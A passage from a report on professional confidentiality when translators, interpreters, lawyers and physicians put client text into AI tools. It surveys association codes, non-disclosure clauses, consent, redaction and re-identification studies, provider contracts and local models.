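| Took the cheaper drug from March 3 to August 10, 2026 | Took the cheaper drug for about five months in 2026 |
| Liver tests three times the normal limit | The same |
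| Insurer's member and claim numbers | Left out |

The age may stay because it is under 90, and the year may stay too. The physician asks the tool for a letter with blanks for the name, dates and numbers, then fills them in on the practice's own computer. This works well for an appeal because the argument depends on which treatments failed and hardly at all on the patient's identity. It would work poorly for an 80-page chart, where relatives' names and exact dates can appear anywhere in the notes.

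The rheumatologist could easily undo this work by uploading the insurer's refusal letter for the chatbot to answer point by point, because the letter has Lopez's name, address and member number at the top. Typing out the insurer's reasons is safer. The rheumatologist should also check whether the hospital allows personal accounts at all, because the employee at the Dutch medical practice violated the employer's rules as well as the patients' privacy.

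The physician has to compare the draft with the chart before signing, whichever tool wrote it. A model may add a plausible drug that Lopez never took or cite a study that doesn't exist, and the insurer would be entitled to treat either error as the physician's own false statement.

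## When may a translator put a client's text into an AI tool?

A translator may generally put a client's text into an AI tool if the contract with the client allows it and the tool's provider will keep the text confidential. The contract usually matters more than any professional code. The leading associations in the United States, Britain and Australia all require confidentiality, but none bans AI tools, and only the Australian one clearly expects clients to be told beforehand about the use of AI.

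### Agencies, freelancers and voluntary codes

Most translators answer to an association only if they join one, but the Australian system applies more widely. NAATI, which certifies translators and interpreters for Australia and New Zealand, has more than 9,000 certified practitioners. Its *Position Statement on Use of AI for Translation and Interpreting Purposes* treats all of them as bound by a code of ethics that includes confidentiality.

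Translators also differ from lawyers and physicians in whom they work for. A freelance translator's client is often an agency, which may work for a law firm, which works for the company whose secrets are in the document. The freelancer sees only the contract with the agency. If the company told its law firm never to use AI, that instruction may not have reached the freelancer.

The agency may even choose the tool. *Whistleblowing on AI*, a conference abstract very critical of agencies, argues that they have increasingly imposed machine translation on freelancers since DeepL launched its translator in 2017, and used it to cut rates and shorten deadlines. *Translation technologies for professionals within and beyond the language industries* (Bowker, Nurminen and Sánchez-Gijón, 2025) makes the milder point that a client or employer sometimes dictates which tool to use.

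If an agency sends a freelancer a machine translation to correct, the AI provider had the text before the freelancer did. The freelancer can hardly breach a duty to the agency by using the agency's own tool. But the agency may not have had the end client's permission to share the text, and the freelancer usually has no way to check.

In Europe, data protection law may require a translator to get the client's permission before using an AI tool, even if neither the contract nor the translators' association's code mentions AI. A freelancer who translates medical reports on a hospital's instructions is probably a processor under the GDPR, and would therefore need the hospital's written authorization before bringing in another processor, such as an AI company.

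### What the associations require

The confidentiality principle in the American Translators Association (ATA) code covers any privileged or confidential information that members receive through their work. ATA's *Code of Ethics and Professional Practice Commentary* extends this to the fact that a translation has taken place, even if the document is already public. In its example, a company orders translations of published marketing materials while deciding whether to enter a new market, and a competitor who heard about the order could guess the plan. Similarly, even if a brochure is public, a prompt that asks a chatbot for a version "for our launch in Brazil next spring" reveals more than the brochure does.

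Neither the code nor the commentary mentions AI or machine translation. The commentary does say that translators asking colleagues for help should give enough context to explain the problem but limit and disguise the details. That rule would work quite well for chatbots too. For example, a translator could ask what a "drag-along right" is without pasting in the shareholders' agreement.

In a statement on AI that its board approved on May 3, 2025, ATA warns that AI platforms "may store, process, or even repurpose" what users enter, and that this can breach confidentiality agreements and data protection law. The warning is accurate but includes no guidance for members on what to do. In most of the statement, ATA argues that clients still need expert human translators, which its members have an obvious interest in hearing.

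The Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) in Britain does mention technology in the code it adopted on October 17, 2025. Besides protecting client information, members "should" understand the benefits and risks of technology and use it "appropriately", while complying with the law and their contracts. Whether a translator may use an AI tool therefore depends largely on what counts as appropriate, which ITI deliberately left open. Robertson (2025), in *More than rules*, explains that the group revising the code wanted it to be less prescriptive and leave more room for professional judgment. Robertson's description of the code as containing "explicit guidance on technology use" is generous, since the guidance is a single sentence.

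ITI's members must also be "honest, truthful and transparent" in all their business practices. This surely forbids a translator who uses AI to deny it when a client asks. It is less clear whether a translator who isn't asked must say so. ITI's *Code of Ethics* (2025), a record of a discussion held after the new code took effect, suggests that ITI hadn't settled the point. The participants wanted guidance on AI urgently and broadly agreed on only one principle, that members should be open about whether and how they use it. They also wanted new model terms of business covering the confidentiality of text put into AI systems. ITI had taken its old model terms off its website because they were out of date.

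The strictest statement comes from AUSIT, the Australian association. Hlavac (2025), in *AUSIT Position Statement*, writes that translation providers who use AI are "obliged to inform clients or end users", who can then refuse and ask for a human translation. The statement bases this duty on the Australian government's AI principles, but the government describes them as voluntary and "aspirational", so the duty has to rest on AUSIT's own authority or on a contract.

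The statement also doesn't make clear which freelancers the duty covers. Its next paragraph asks "providers" to tell translators and revisers when AI has produced the first draft, so the word there must mean agencies. A freelancer who deals directly with a client is presumably a provider too, but one who works through an agency could argue that the agency should inform the client.

In separate advice on confidentiality, AUSIT tells translators to remove all identifying data before using AI and to read the terms of any software that might expose a client's text, including email, cloud storage and grammar checkers. Grammar checkers are easy to forget, so a translator who avoids ChatGPT may still let a browser extension send the finished translation to another company.

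The same care is needed with computer-assisted translation (CAT) software, which divides a document into segments and suggests earlier translations of similar ones. Many of these programs can also fetch suggestions from a machine translation service. If that feature is on, the program may send the client's text to the provider as the translator works through the file, without the translator pasting it anywhere.

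The International Federation of Translators (FIT) published a position paper on machine translation in June 2025. FIT uses the term for neural machine translation, generative AI prompted to translate, and any other automatic system. This broad definition is sensible for confidentiality, since it makes little difference to a client whether a chatbot or a translation website received the text. FIT's members are associations, so it has no freelance members to discipline.

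| Document | Must the translator disclose AI use? | Must the client consent? | Does it rule out free tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATA code and commentary | Doesn't mention AI | Doesn't mention AI; subcontracting to a colleague needs permission | No |
| ATA statement on AI, May 2025 | No | No | No, but it warns about storage and reuse |
| ITI code, October 2025 | Not expressly, but members must be "transparent" | Only if the law or the contract requires it | No |
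| AUSIT statement, November 2025 | Yes, for providers | In effect, because the client may refuse | No, but it contrasts free and paid terms |
| NAATI statement, March 2025 | No | No | No, but it warns that they don't guarantee security |

NAATI does add that confidentiality may sometimes call for a human translation. It leaves the translator to advise the client on when.

Critics called translators' codes vague long before chatbots existed. In *Moral ambiguity*, McDonough Dolmaya (2011) compared 17 codes from 15 countries and found that only confidentiality and competence appeared in all of them. Twelve covered accuracy, but several of those required a "faithful" translation without defining the term. None of the 17 codes covered software or technology.

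McDonough Dolmaya then compared the codes with 82 discussion threads in an online translators' forum. Translators there raised ethical questions about technology, but not about privacy. One wondered whether to accept a job that required buying the agency's software, and another's client wanted them to use a pirated CAT program. Seven years later, in a position paper on machine translation, ATA (2018) advised casual users of free translation websites not to expect much privacy, and distinguished them from businesses, which need secure translations. ITI's code has since addressed technology, but "appropriately" has much the same problem as "faithful".

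### Is an AI provider a subcontractor?

Translators have long passed work to one another, and their associations have rules for it. Under ATA's commentary, translators may not subcontract to a colleague without the client's express permission. ITI doesn't require permission, but its members must take responsibility for work they subcontract "to other professionals" and may engage only subcontractors committed to the principles of ITI's code.

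If an AI provider counted as a subcontractor under ITI's rule, a member could take responsibility for the work by checking the translation carefully, but ensuring the provider's commitment to the code would be much harder. The code's principles include confidentiality, but also professional development and courtesy to colleagues, which hardly apply to DeepL. A business contract might reasonably satisfy the confidentiality principle, but consumer terms that let the company train on the text would not. The subcontracting rule would then exclude most free tools, although the code never mentions them.

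The wording can be read either way. "Other professionals" suggests people, and ITI covers technology in a separate clause, so the drafters probably thought of AI as a tool. But the sentence about commitment refers only to "subcontractors", which can be companies, and a machine that writes the first draft does work a human subcontractor might have done.

Treating AI as a tool seems the better reading. Members must protect client information either way, but the choice of reading affects how much they have to find out in advance. Under the subcontracting rule, they would need some assurance from the provider itself, while the technology clause requires only a general understanding of the risks.

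ATA's rule refers to "a colleague", which a chatbot isn't. But the rule falls under ATA's principle on representing one's capabilities honestly, which applies rather well to AI too. A client who chose a translator for their knowledge of patent law could feel as misled by a chatbot's draft as by an unknown translator's.

### Confidentiality clauses and ISO 17100

A typical non-disclosure agreement between an agency and a freelancer is stricter than any of these codes. It forbids the freelancer from showing documents to third parties without written consent and requires them to destroy the files after the job. Translators who enter text into an AI tool are giving it to a third party, as Hlavac points out, whether the tool is paid or free. On a literal reading, using even a well-protected business account breaches the agreement unless the agency has consented or the agreement exempts service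 providers.

Taken literally, the agreement would also forbid Gmail. Agencies send their files by email, so a freelancer can fairly assume that they accept its use. Assuming that they also accept an AI provider is riskier, particularly if the provider may train on the text.

Law Insider's *MT use by the Translator* reproduces a sample clause that lets a translator use machine translation built into their CAT software or on a website, free or paid, if the agency supplies no tool and their agreement doesn't forbid it. The translator must still comply with the agreement's confidentiality and data protection terms, and the clause warns that a provider's reuse of the text may violate them. The agency gets faster work, but the freelancer has to read the provider's terms and takes the blame for misreading them. The sample's origin is unknown, and one sample can't show how common such clauses are.

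An agency may also promise clients that it will follow ISO 17100, an international standard for translation services. The 2015 edition requires the provider to have equipment for handling, storing and disposing of documents safely and confidentially. This requirement is too general to settle which AI tools are acceptable.

ISO 17100 may still affect whether a freelancer has to disclose using AI, because it doesn't cover machine translation that a person then corrects. ISO 18587 covers that process. If an agency has sold an ISO 17100 translation and the freelancer secretly corrects a machine's draft, the client doesn't get the service it paid for, even if the text stays confidential.

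Court rules can restrict translators too. Hlavac cites a practice note from the Supreme Court of New South Wales with a general prohibition on generative AI for affidavits, witness statements and material produced on subpoena, among other things. A translator can't tell from a letter alone that it was produced on subpoena, so a law firm that sends such documents for translation should say so.

### Interpreters and live speech

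Interpreters can't redact speech in advance, because they don't know a speaker will mention a name until they hear it. A common kind of machine interpreting converts speech to text, translates the text and reads the translation aloud in a synthetic voice. The provider may therefore have a recording of the conversation and a transcript in each language.

AUSIT wants providers of such services to explain what data the tool collects and where it goes. It also wants clients to be able to refuse without penalty and to switch to a human interpreter at any time. Switching keeps the rest of the conversation from the provider, but doesn't take back what the provider has already received. For example, a client who becomes uncomfortable with the tool while describing an assault may already have disclosed the most sensitive details.

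The client who booked the interpreter is rarely the only person speaking, so recording laws like the one behind the California lawsuits over ambient scribes may require everyone's permission.

A human interpreter may also use AI while working. InterpretBank, for example, has a cloud tool that listens to the speaker and displays names, numbers and technical terms on a screen. This helps because numbers are hard to remember while interpreting, but the tool's provider also receives the speech. A May 2026 position paper on AI in interpreting by the German conference interpreters' association points out that human interpreters work under strict confidentiality rules (VKD's *Positionspapier* (2026)). Those rules protect the speaker less if the interpreter's software sends the speech to a company that isn't subject to them.

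Disclosure during preparation is easier to overlook. Before a conference, an interpreter may upload the speaker's draft to a chatbot and ask for a list of technical terms. AUSIT still classifies the interpreting as "human-generated" because the interpreter doesn't use AI during the event. That label makes sense as a description of who did the interpreting, but a company that chose a human interpreter to keep its quarterly results secret would be surprised to learn that the interpreter had already sent them to a chatbot provider.

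The associations have paid more attention to whether machines interpret well than to confidentiality. FIT's *Position and Discussion Papers* include one from August 2024 that firmly opposes replacing human interpreters with unsupervised machines because of the risk of errors. The World Health Organization's interpreting team assessed an AI interpreting tool on 90 speeches for content, expression and delivery, according to Hlavac, but did not examine confidentiality.

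### Do translators understand their tools' privacy terms?

There is little direct evidence on whether translators know what their tools do with a client's text. Bowker and colleagues summarize two surveys that don't measure this but do show which tools translators use. Among 79 professional translators in Denmark, use of CAT software was widespread, use of machine translation was more sporadic and use of generative AI was rare. Among 51 literary translators in Spain, 47% used machine translation and 24% had begun to use generative AI. Many of the translators in Spain had ethical and legal concerns about generative AI. Both surveys date from early in the development of generative AI, so their figures for its use are probably too low by now.

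The closest evidence on privacy comes mostly from people who aren't translators:

- Staff at a Dutch hospital who used machine translation and generative AI with patients had little awareness of the confidentiality risks, or of whether the hospital had a policy.
- In a survey of 101 Greek lawyers, about a third used machine translation, and some were conscious of risks to confidentiality.
- At 15 aid organizations in Jordan, 33 employees, including 13 translators, answered a survey. Free tools were common and formal training was scarce, though data privacy was among the concerns.

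Thirteen translators in one country are too few to show whether professional translators know more about these tools' privacy than hospital staff do. They may well know more, since they use the tools all day and their reputation depends on discretion, but people can use a program every day without reading its privacy policy.

The organizations that advise translators don't always describe the tools' terms correctly. NAATI writes that input to free AI tools "will be used to train and improve the AI model", although ChatGPT lets users of its free version opt out. CIUTI (2025), an international network of university institutes that train translators and interpreters, goes further and claims that a message translated with a tool becomes "part of the dataset", along with all the personal information in it. This is wrong for a business account whose provider promises not to train on customers'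 text.

These mistakes at least encourage caution, but AUSIT's comparison of free and paid tools could discourage it. It compares the free version of ChatGPT with ChatGPT Enterprise, and Google Translate with Google's paid translation service for software developers. Each description is fair, but a freelancer is more likely to have a monthly ChatGPT Plus subscription than an Enterprise contract, and might conclude from the headings that Plus is protected too, although it is on consumer terms.

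### A merger contract due tomorrow

Suppose a freelancer in Leeds, a member of ITI, translates from German for an agency. At four on Tuesday afternoon the agency sends a 9,000-word merger contract and wants the translation by five on Wednesday. Their non-disclosure agreement forbids showing documents to third parties without written consent but doesn't mention AI. A careful translator might manage 3,000 words of legal text in a day, so the deadline is hardly realistic without machine translation or a second translator.

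The freelancer cannot use their own ChatGPT Plus account, because OpenAI would be a third party, nobody has consented, and the settings may allow OpenAI to train on the text. A free translation site would be at least as bad, as the Translate.com case shows. A business account with a promise to delete the text would protect the merging companies much better, but its provider is also a third party, so the freelancer still needs consent.

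Removing the companies' names wouldn't solve the problem, because someone may still work out who is buying whom from the price, the industry and the list of countries whose regulators must approve the deal. Even the fact that a merger is planned is secret. If either company is publicly traded, securities law may also restrict who can learn about the merger before it is announced.

The freelancer should therefore send the agency a short email before accepting the job. It should explain that the deadline requires machine translation and ask whether the agency has a tool that its client has approved for this document. In case there isn't one, the email should also name the business tool the freelancer would use and request written consent. If the project manager replies "use whatever you like", the freelancer should ask again whether the client has agreed. The agency's casual permission may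 protect the freelancer from the agency, but it does little to protect the two companies.

If the agency refuses, the freelancer could run a translation model on their own computer, provided the computer is powerful enough and the model handles German legal language well. CIUTI is right that this kind of confidentiality takes a considerable investment in equipment. The freelancer also can't set it up for the first time on an evening when they have 9,000 words to translate.

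The freelancer could also ask for three days, or suggest that the agency divide the contract among several translators who have signed the same agreement. Raising the problem early is consistent with ITI's code, which requires members to tell clients promptly about anything that affects the agreed outcome. But commercial pressure discourages this, because the agency may offer the job to someone who asks no questions and delivers on time, and it might never find out from the translation how that person did the work.

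After the job, the translator has to delete both the document and the sentences from it that are saved in the CAT software. The software stores each sentence with its translation so that it can suggest it again. If the freelancer leaves the merger contract in that memory, a sentence from it may come up months later in a job for another client.

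## How well do consent, redaction and contracts protect clients?

Clients are safest when their text never reaches a provider, which usually means running a model on the professional's own computer. Professionals more often rely on the client's consent, on removing names, or on a contract. Consent can make a disclosure permissible without making it safer. Redaction hides names much better than it hides clients' identities. With a contract, a professional can verify only a small part of what the provider promises.

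### Can a client judge the risk?

People can understand a well-written consent form. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* reports a randomized trial in which 86.4% of 884 participants scored at least five out of seven on a comprehension test, and adding a video to the text made no difference. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, 275 Romanian adults who read a medical scenario scored an average of 6.81 out of 8. However, their scores were only moderately related to how well they thought they had understood, so a client who says "I understand" may be wrong.

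The people who wrote those forms presumably knew the facts, but a physician explaining an AI tool often doesn't. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI scribes at a New York medical center, found that many clinicians were unsure how the tool stored its data. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family physicians around Toronto. Fifteen described the demands of introducing the scribe and getting consent, which took up limited consultation time, particularly when the patient had come about something sensitive.

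Whether patients consent depends heavily on what they hear. Of the 103 patients whom Lawrence and colleagues surveyed, 84 agreed to an AI scribe after a brief description, but only 57 agreed after a longer one that covered the AI features, data storage and the company's involvement. For about a quarter of the patients, consent depended on not having heard the details. Sixty-one patients didn't want the vendor to have their data, so at least 42 of them must have initially agreed to a tool that normally gives the vendor that data. Most of these patients had college degrees and all had volunteered for a paid survey, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

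The ABA's consent standard is also hard to meet because the lawyer must tell the client how large the risk is. The lawyer can learn from a tool's terms that contractors may see some chats, but can't work out how likely they are to open this client's bank statements. Nobody has measured that risk, so the client can't weigh it. The lawyer can at least explain this and describe what would happen in the worst case.

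Clients may also misunderstand what privacy controls do. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Participants struggled to understand what it means to opt out of training or to process text only on their own device. They liked deletion best, although many doubted it would fully work. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes earlier research in which many users had wrong expectations about both opting out and deletion. A lawyer who tells a client "I've turned off training" may therefore leave the client believing that nobody keeps the file.

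### Refusal and other people in the file

Clients can realistically refuse the use of AI only if the professional can do the work another way at a price they can afford. A divorce client can pay for three more hours of reading, but for a translator's client who needs 9,000 words tomorrow, the only alternative may be a later deadline.

Patients may also agree because they like their doctor. One physician in the New York study reported that patients say "Anything to help you, Doc." Patients who feel unable to refuse can still protect themselves by saying less, which could leave the physician with a worse medical history despite their consent. If a scribe were recording, about half of those surveyed would be more likely to censor themselves about illegal activity, and 35% about mental health. Some hospital patients, such as some people with dementia or delirium, lack the capacity to consent.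 A junior doctor raised the problem of capacity in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*.

Nobody asks the other people in a client's file for their consent. The divorce file from Sacramento contains information about a spouse, perhaps children, and a therapist who wrote one letter. The lawyer owes the duty of confidentiality to the client, so the client can waive it, but the client can't waive the spouse's rights under data protection law. Ambient scribes also record information about third parties by accident. Ten of the 17 Toronto physicians described notes with material that didn't belong there, such as casual remarks about family members. The practical way to protect these people is to leave information about them out of the prompt, which is a form of redaction.

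### A divorce note without names

Removing names often leaves the details that identify someone. Suppose a family lawyer gives a chatbot this note:

> The client, 41, is a veterinarian in a Vermont county of 27,000 people. She left her husband, a high school ski coach, on March 8, 2025. Their younger child has cystic fibrosis.

A stranger who read it could find her fairly easily:

1. Perhaps 160 of the county's residents are women aged 41.
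2. A county that size might have ten veterinarians, so probably only one of them is a woman of that age.
3. Clinics put their veterinarians' names and photographs on their websites.
4. The husband's job and the date would confirm the guess.

If the lawyer borrowed HIPAA's Safe Harbor list, it would remove the county and the exact date but not the age, the state or the occupation. If Vermont has 400 veterinarians, perhaps eight are women of 41, and probably only one recently left a husband who coaches skiing. The lawyer could write "a professional in her forties" and drop the husband's job, but would have to keep Vermont, because divorce law differs between states, and the child's illness if the question is about child support.

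The lawyer's account can also help identify a client, because the provider knows whose account it is and court records often show which cases a lawyer has. Someone with access to both could look through the lawyer's divorce cases for a veterinarian. Redaction also doesn't hide a client's identity from readers who already know the story. If the husband's lawyer obtained the chat, they would recognize the couple immediately.

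### How often can a model identify someone?

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 redaction tools. The researchers took combinations of details such as birth date, occupation and marital status from American census data, and had a model write medical conversations, meeting transcripts and chatbot sessions based on them. After each tool redacted the texts, another model guessed the missing details. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the search to fewer than five people in the United States.

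On average, the redaction tools left 44% of people identifiable when the text gave details in a standard form, and 69% when it used slang, odd formatting or partly masked numbers. Microsoft's Azure tool did best, at 22% and 33%, but it also removed a lot of harmless text. Presidio, another Microsoft tool, left 48% of people identifiable in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. A translator who relies on such a tool should therefore test it in the source language first.

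Krčo and colleagues used synthetic texts and chose combinations of details that nearly always pointed to one person, so their percentages describe difficult cases. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used 222,949 real notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They removed the HIPAA identifiers with standard software and trained a small language model to predict facts about each patient from the remaining text. It predicted the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. For the patient's borough, it scored 78 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 83 with the identifiers left in, so removing them made little difference. The researchers give the example of an invented patient who is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can infer her sex and probably her income from those details.

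Finding the individual was much harder. The highest success rate was 0.34%, for an attacker assumed to have the full patient database. That is about 37 times the best result from guessing the most common answers. Jiang and colleagues apply this rate to all urban Americans and estimate that more than 800,000 people could be identified. That seems unjustified, because the attacker picks at random from everyone who matches, and many more people would match in a national database. For an ordinary patient, these results are fairly reassuring.

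Redaction is less reassuring for people with a public profile, because a model can now search the web. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, after removing the links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. The process cost $1 to $4 per person. The agent also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work.

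In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had discussed themselves on Reddit. The best models named 47% to 48% of these people. They then masked names, places and organizations in a sample of the interviews whose subjects models had already identified, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. Replacing true details with false ones halved the average success rate, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

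These experiments also favor the attacker, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages or answer questions on Reddit are easy to find. When Wen and Li tried 1,250 real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%), although there may have been more. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a study of well-anonymized Swiss court decisions that found the current risk of re-identification to be low. The risk is still much greater for a surgeon with a faculty web page than for a retired bus driver, even if the lawyer redacts both files equally carefully.

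Even names can be hard to find reliably. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports that one trained tool found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while simpler tools that used dictionaries found 97%. A tool that scores well on one hospital's notes may do poorly on another's.

Repeated rewriting works better than deleting words once. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tests a method in which software rewrites a text, checks whether a model can still identify the person, and adjusts the text. Attackers identified 0 to 7 of 53 people after this process, and the texts kept 72% to 76% of their usefulness by the researchers' measure. A single rewrite protected people much less. Krčo and colleagues found that a similar method left 2% of people identifiable when given the exact details to look for, but 56% when given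 a generic list. A lawyer who knows the file can supply a much better list than the software's default.

### What redaction takes away

The details that identify a client are often the ones the model needs. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compares how five models performed on the same tasks with and without identifying details. The researchers' software replaced each name, place or amount with a consistent label, so that London might become "LOC-1" throughout. The table gives scores for GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

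| Task | Original text | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Translating English into German | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning about a long story | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Answering questions from supplied documents | 0.80 | 0.32 |

(Translation scores are low because they measure overlap with one human translation, and a good translator may choose other words.)

The last row matters most to lawyers because asking questions about a set of documents is one of the main things they want from AI. In another test, labels replaced the two exchange rates in a question about the euro, and the model concluded that the euro had fallen when it had risen. Blacking out the details was worse than using labels, and cut the score for reasoning about a story from 0.70 to 0.52. Telling the model that someone had anonymized the text didn't help.

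Part of the loss came from poor redaction software, which also hid "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses. A person would make better redactions, and newer models might handle labels better. But no one can compare two settlement offers if the amounts are redacted.

Medical notes have a similar problem. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) points out that blacking out every detected detail also removes clinical content and makes it impossible to follow a patient from one note to the next. A language model redacting the notes may also change clinically relevant facts, according to *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025). The physician has to check the redacted note against the original before using it.

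*Towards Privacy-Preserving Machine Translation at the Inference Stage* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that many translators could imitate by hand. In a sentence about something Apple will do on Friday, for example, software on the user's computer replaces "Apple" and "Friday" with placeholders. The cloud service translates the rest, and the user's computer then translates the two words from a dictionary and puts them back. On Chinese news, this lowered the translation score from 22.8 to about 20.9 out of 100 with a translation model trained to handle placeholders, and to 18.9 without that training.

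That is a modest loss if someone marks the private terms by hand. When software had to find them, nearly a fifth still reached the translation service in one test. The method also covers only names, places, organizations, times and quantities, so a clause that describes an unannounced product would be sent unchanged. The placeholders also cause grammar problems, because a translator working into Spanish needs to know whether "PERSON-1" is a man or a woman and whether "ORG-2" is one company or several. A freelancer who has to mark up 9,000 words, repair the grammar and restore every figure may save little time compared with translating the contract without AI.

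### What can a professional verify in a contract?

Unlike consent or redaction, a contract binds the provider, but a professional has to take most of it on trust. National Magazine's *Why some lawyers are turning off the internet to use AI* describes the promises that the legal publisher Lexis makes about its AI tool, Protégé. The company says it doesn't train AI models on customers' data, deletes conversations within 90 days and deletes documents after ten minutes of inactivity. The writer still wanted to know whether the training promise covers all models or only the core ones, how anyone verifies deletion, and where the data is in the meantime.

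Lawyers can check the contract's wording and the account's settings. They can see that a deleted chat has disappeared from the screen, but they can't confirm that it has been deleted from the provider's servers. To test whether the provider trains on their chats, they could enter details about an invented client and ask a later model about that client. If the model reproduced those details, that would be strong evidence of training, but failure to do so would prove very little, because models memorize only a small part of their training data.

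An outside audit helps more, since auditors can examine systems that customers never see. Protégé has a security audit every year. Such audits usually test a sample of procedures, such as who has access and whether deletion runs on schedule, over a set period. A security audit may not cover whether the vendor trains models on client data, so a firm should ask for the report and check what it covers. A sole practitioner with one subscription can't negotiate the right to send their own auditors, as large hospitals can.

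If the provider breaks its promise, the firm can end the contract, as UCSF did with Target America, and perhaps sue. To win, it would have to prove what happened inside the provider's systems and what loss resulted, and business software contracts commonly cap the damages. The client, who suffers most, usually isn't a party to the contract. No remedy makes the information secret again. The risk of losing business customers probably gives providers a stronger reason to keep their promises than the risk of being sued by one.

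AI companies also change their terms. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found 22 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy between February 2021 and June 2025, or about one every ten weeks. Anthropic had 13 in a little over two years. New products and regulators' actions were the main reasons for the changes. AI companies' policies were also about 54% longer than those for ordinary software and required college-level reading skills. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 28 documents from six chatbot developers, criticizes ambiguous words such as "may" in descriptions of training.

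Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of having their data used for training. Professionals are probably more careful, but one who read the policy in January may be relying on old terms by April. A negotiated business contract can fix the terms for its duration, or at least require notice of changes, which is a good reason to pay for one even if the model is the same.

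A contract can't override a court order like the one OpenAI received in 2025, but it can require the provider to warn the firm about a legal demand so that the firm can object.

Despite these weaknesses, none of the leaks described earlier involved a provider that trained on business customers' data against its contract, and several began with careless staff. A professional with a sound contract should probably worry more about whether everyone in the office is using the right account than about whether the provider is lying.

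### Running a model on the office computer

A local model is a file that a user downloads together with a program to run it. The program loads the model into the computer's memory and does all the calculations there, so the text doesn't have to leave the computer. The user can easily check this by turning off the internet connection and seeing whether the model still answers.

Memory is the main limit on which models a computer can run. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, each of which takes up about half a byte in compressed form. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 4 gigabytes, plus room for the text, and runs on many ordinary laptops. A model with 72 billion needs about 36 gigabytes and an expensive computer, while one with a trillion needs about 500 gigabytes and a server.

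Installing a small model takes little skill. A writer for National Magazine installed the free program LM Studio on a four-year-old MacBook Pro, with setup help from ChatGPT, and estimates that others could do it in 20 minutes. The models could do basic tasks with text files, but not quite well enough to be a real solution. The laptop couldn't run a model large enough to read scanned pages, which make up most of the evidence that Canadian prosecutors send to defense lawyers. The writer expected to spend about $3,000 on a better machine.

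The loss in quality from using a local model depends mostly on the user's hardware. In the translation test by Deußer and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.24, while one with 72 billion scored 0.30, the same as GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap cloud model even when it was new, so the local models would probably look worse beside a stronger cloud model. Krčo and colleagues gave the same redaction instructions to an 8-billion-parameter model and to OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1. In the easier texts, the small model left 37% of people identifiable, compared with 26% for GPT-4.1.

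Newer downloadable models compare better with cloud models than earlier ones did. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash were among the five strongest of the 15 setups that Wen and Li tested in 2026. A hospital or large firm with its own server may lose fairly little quality by keeping its text in-house, but a freelance translator with a laptop will notice the difference, particularly in long or scanned documents.

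Using a local model also makes the professional responsible for security. A thief who takes an unencrypted laptop gets everything on it, including the documents and chat history. The laptop may automatically copy its folders to a cloud storage account, which would put the text back on another company's computers. Some programs for local models can search the web or connect to cloud models, so the user has to check that these features are off. A backup may also still contain a deleted chat, although National Magazine's writer says that a deleted chat is gone.

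A good business account could well be the safer choice against an ordinary burglar or hacker, because a large AI company has a security department and a sole practitioner may not keep passwords secure. A local model is much better if the worry is that the provider will train on client data, that its contractors will read the data out of curiosity, or that a court will order the provider to hand it over. A local model wouldn't have helped Bradley Heppner, since the FBI took his copies from his home.

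Professionals can also use a local model to redact a document and a cloud model for the harder work. This avoids sending names to one cloud service to hide them from another. The local model will miss some details, so someone still has to read the redacted text before it leaves the office.

The table compares the safeguards. Zero data retention has its own row because it limits more than an ordinary business contract does.

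| Safeguard | Training use | Staff access at the provider | Breach | Court order | The user's own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's consent | Allows it | Allows it | No protection | No protection | Doesn't cover files the client never agreed to share |
| Redaction | The model may learn the facts but not the name | Staff see the facts and might guess the person | Less harm if the text gets out | Opponents will recognize the case | One missed name can undo it |
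| Business contract | Forbids it, but the customer can't check | Limits it | May require prompt notice | May require a warning; the provider must still obey | No help if someone uses a personal account |
| Zero data retention | Leaves no stored text to train on, with exceptions | Leaves little to read, with exceptions | Leaves little to steal from the provider | Leaves little to hand over | Some features store files anyway |
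| Local model | Prevents it | Prevents it | Depends on the professional's own security | The demand goes to the professional, who can object | Automatic backup or a web feature may send text out |

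## Do professionals follow these rules, and who enforces them?

Most lawyers and physicians in recent surveys use AI at work, and some admit using tools their employer has not approved. Reliable figures on how many put client or patient information into an unprotected account are hard to find. Regulators have suspended lawyers for citing cases that don't exist. But there appears to be no published English-language case in which a regulator punished an individual lawyer or physician only for giving client information to an AI tool.

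### What the surveys count

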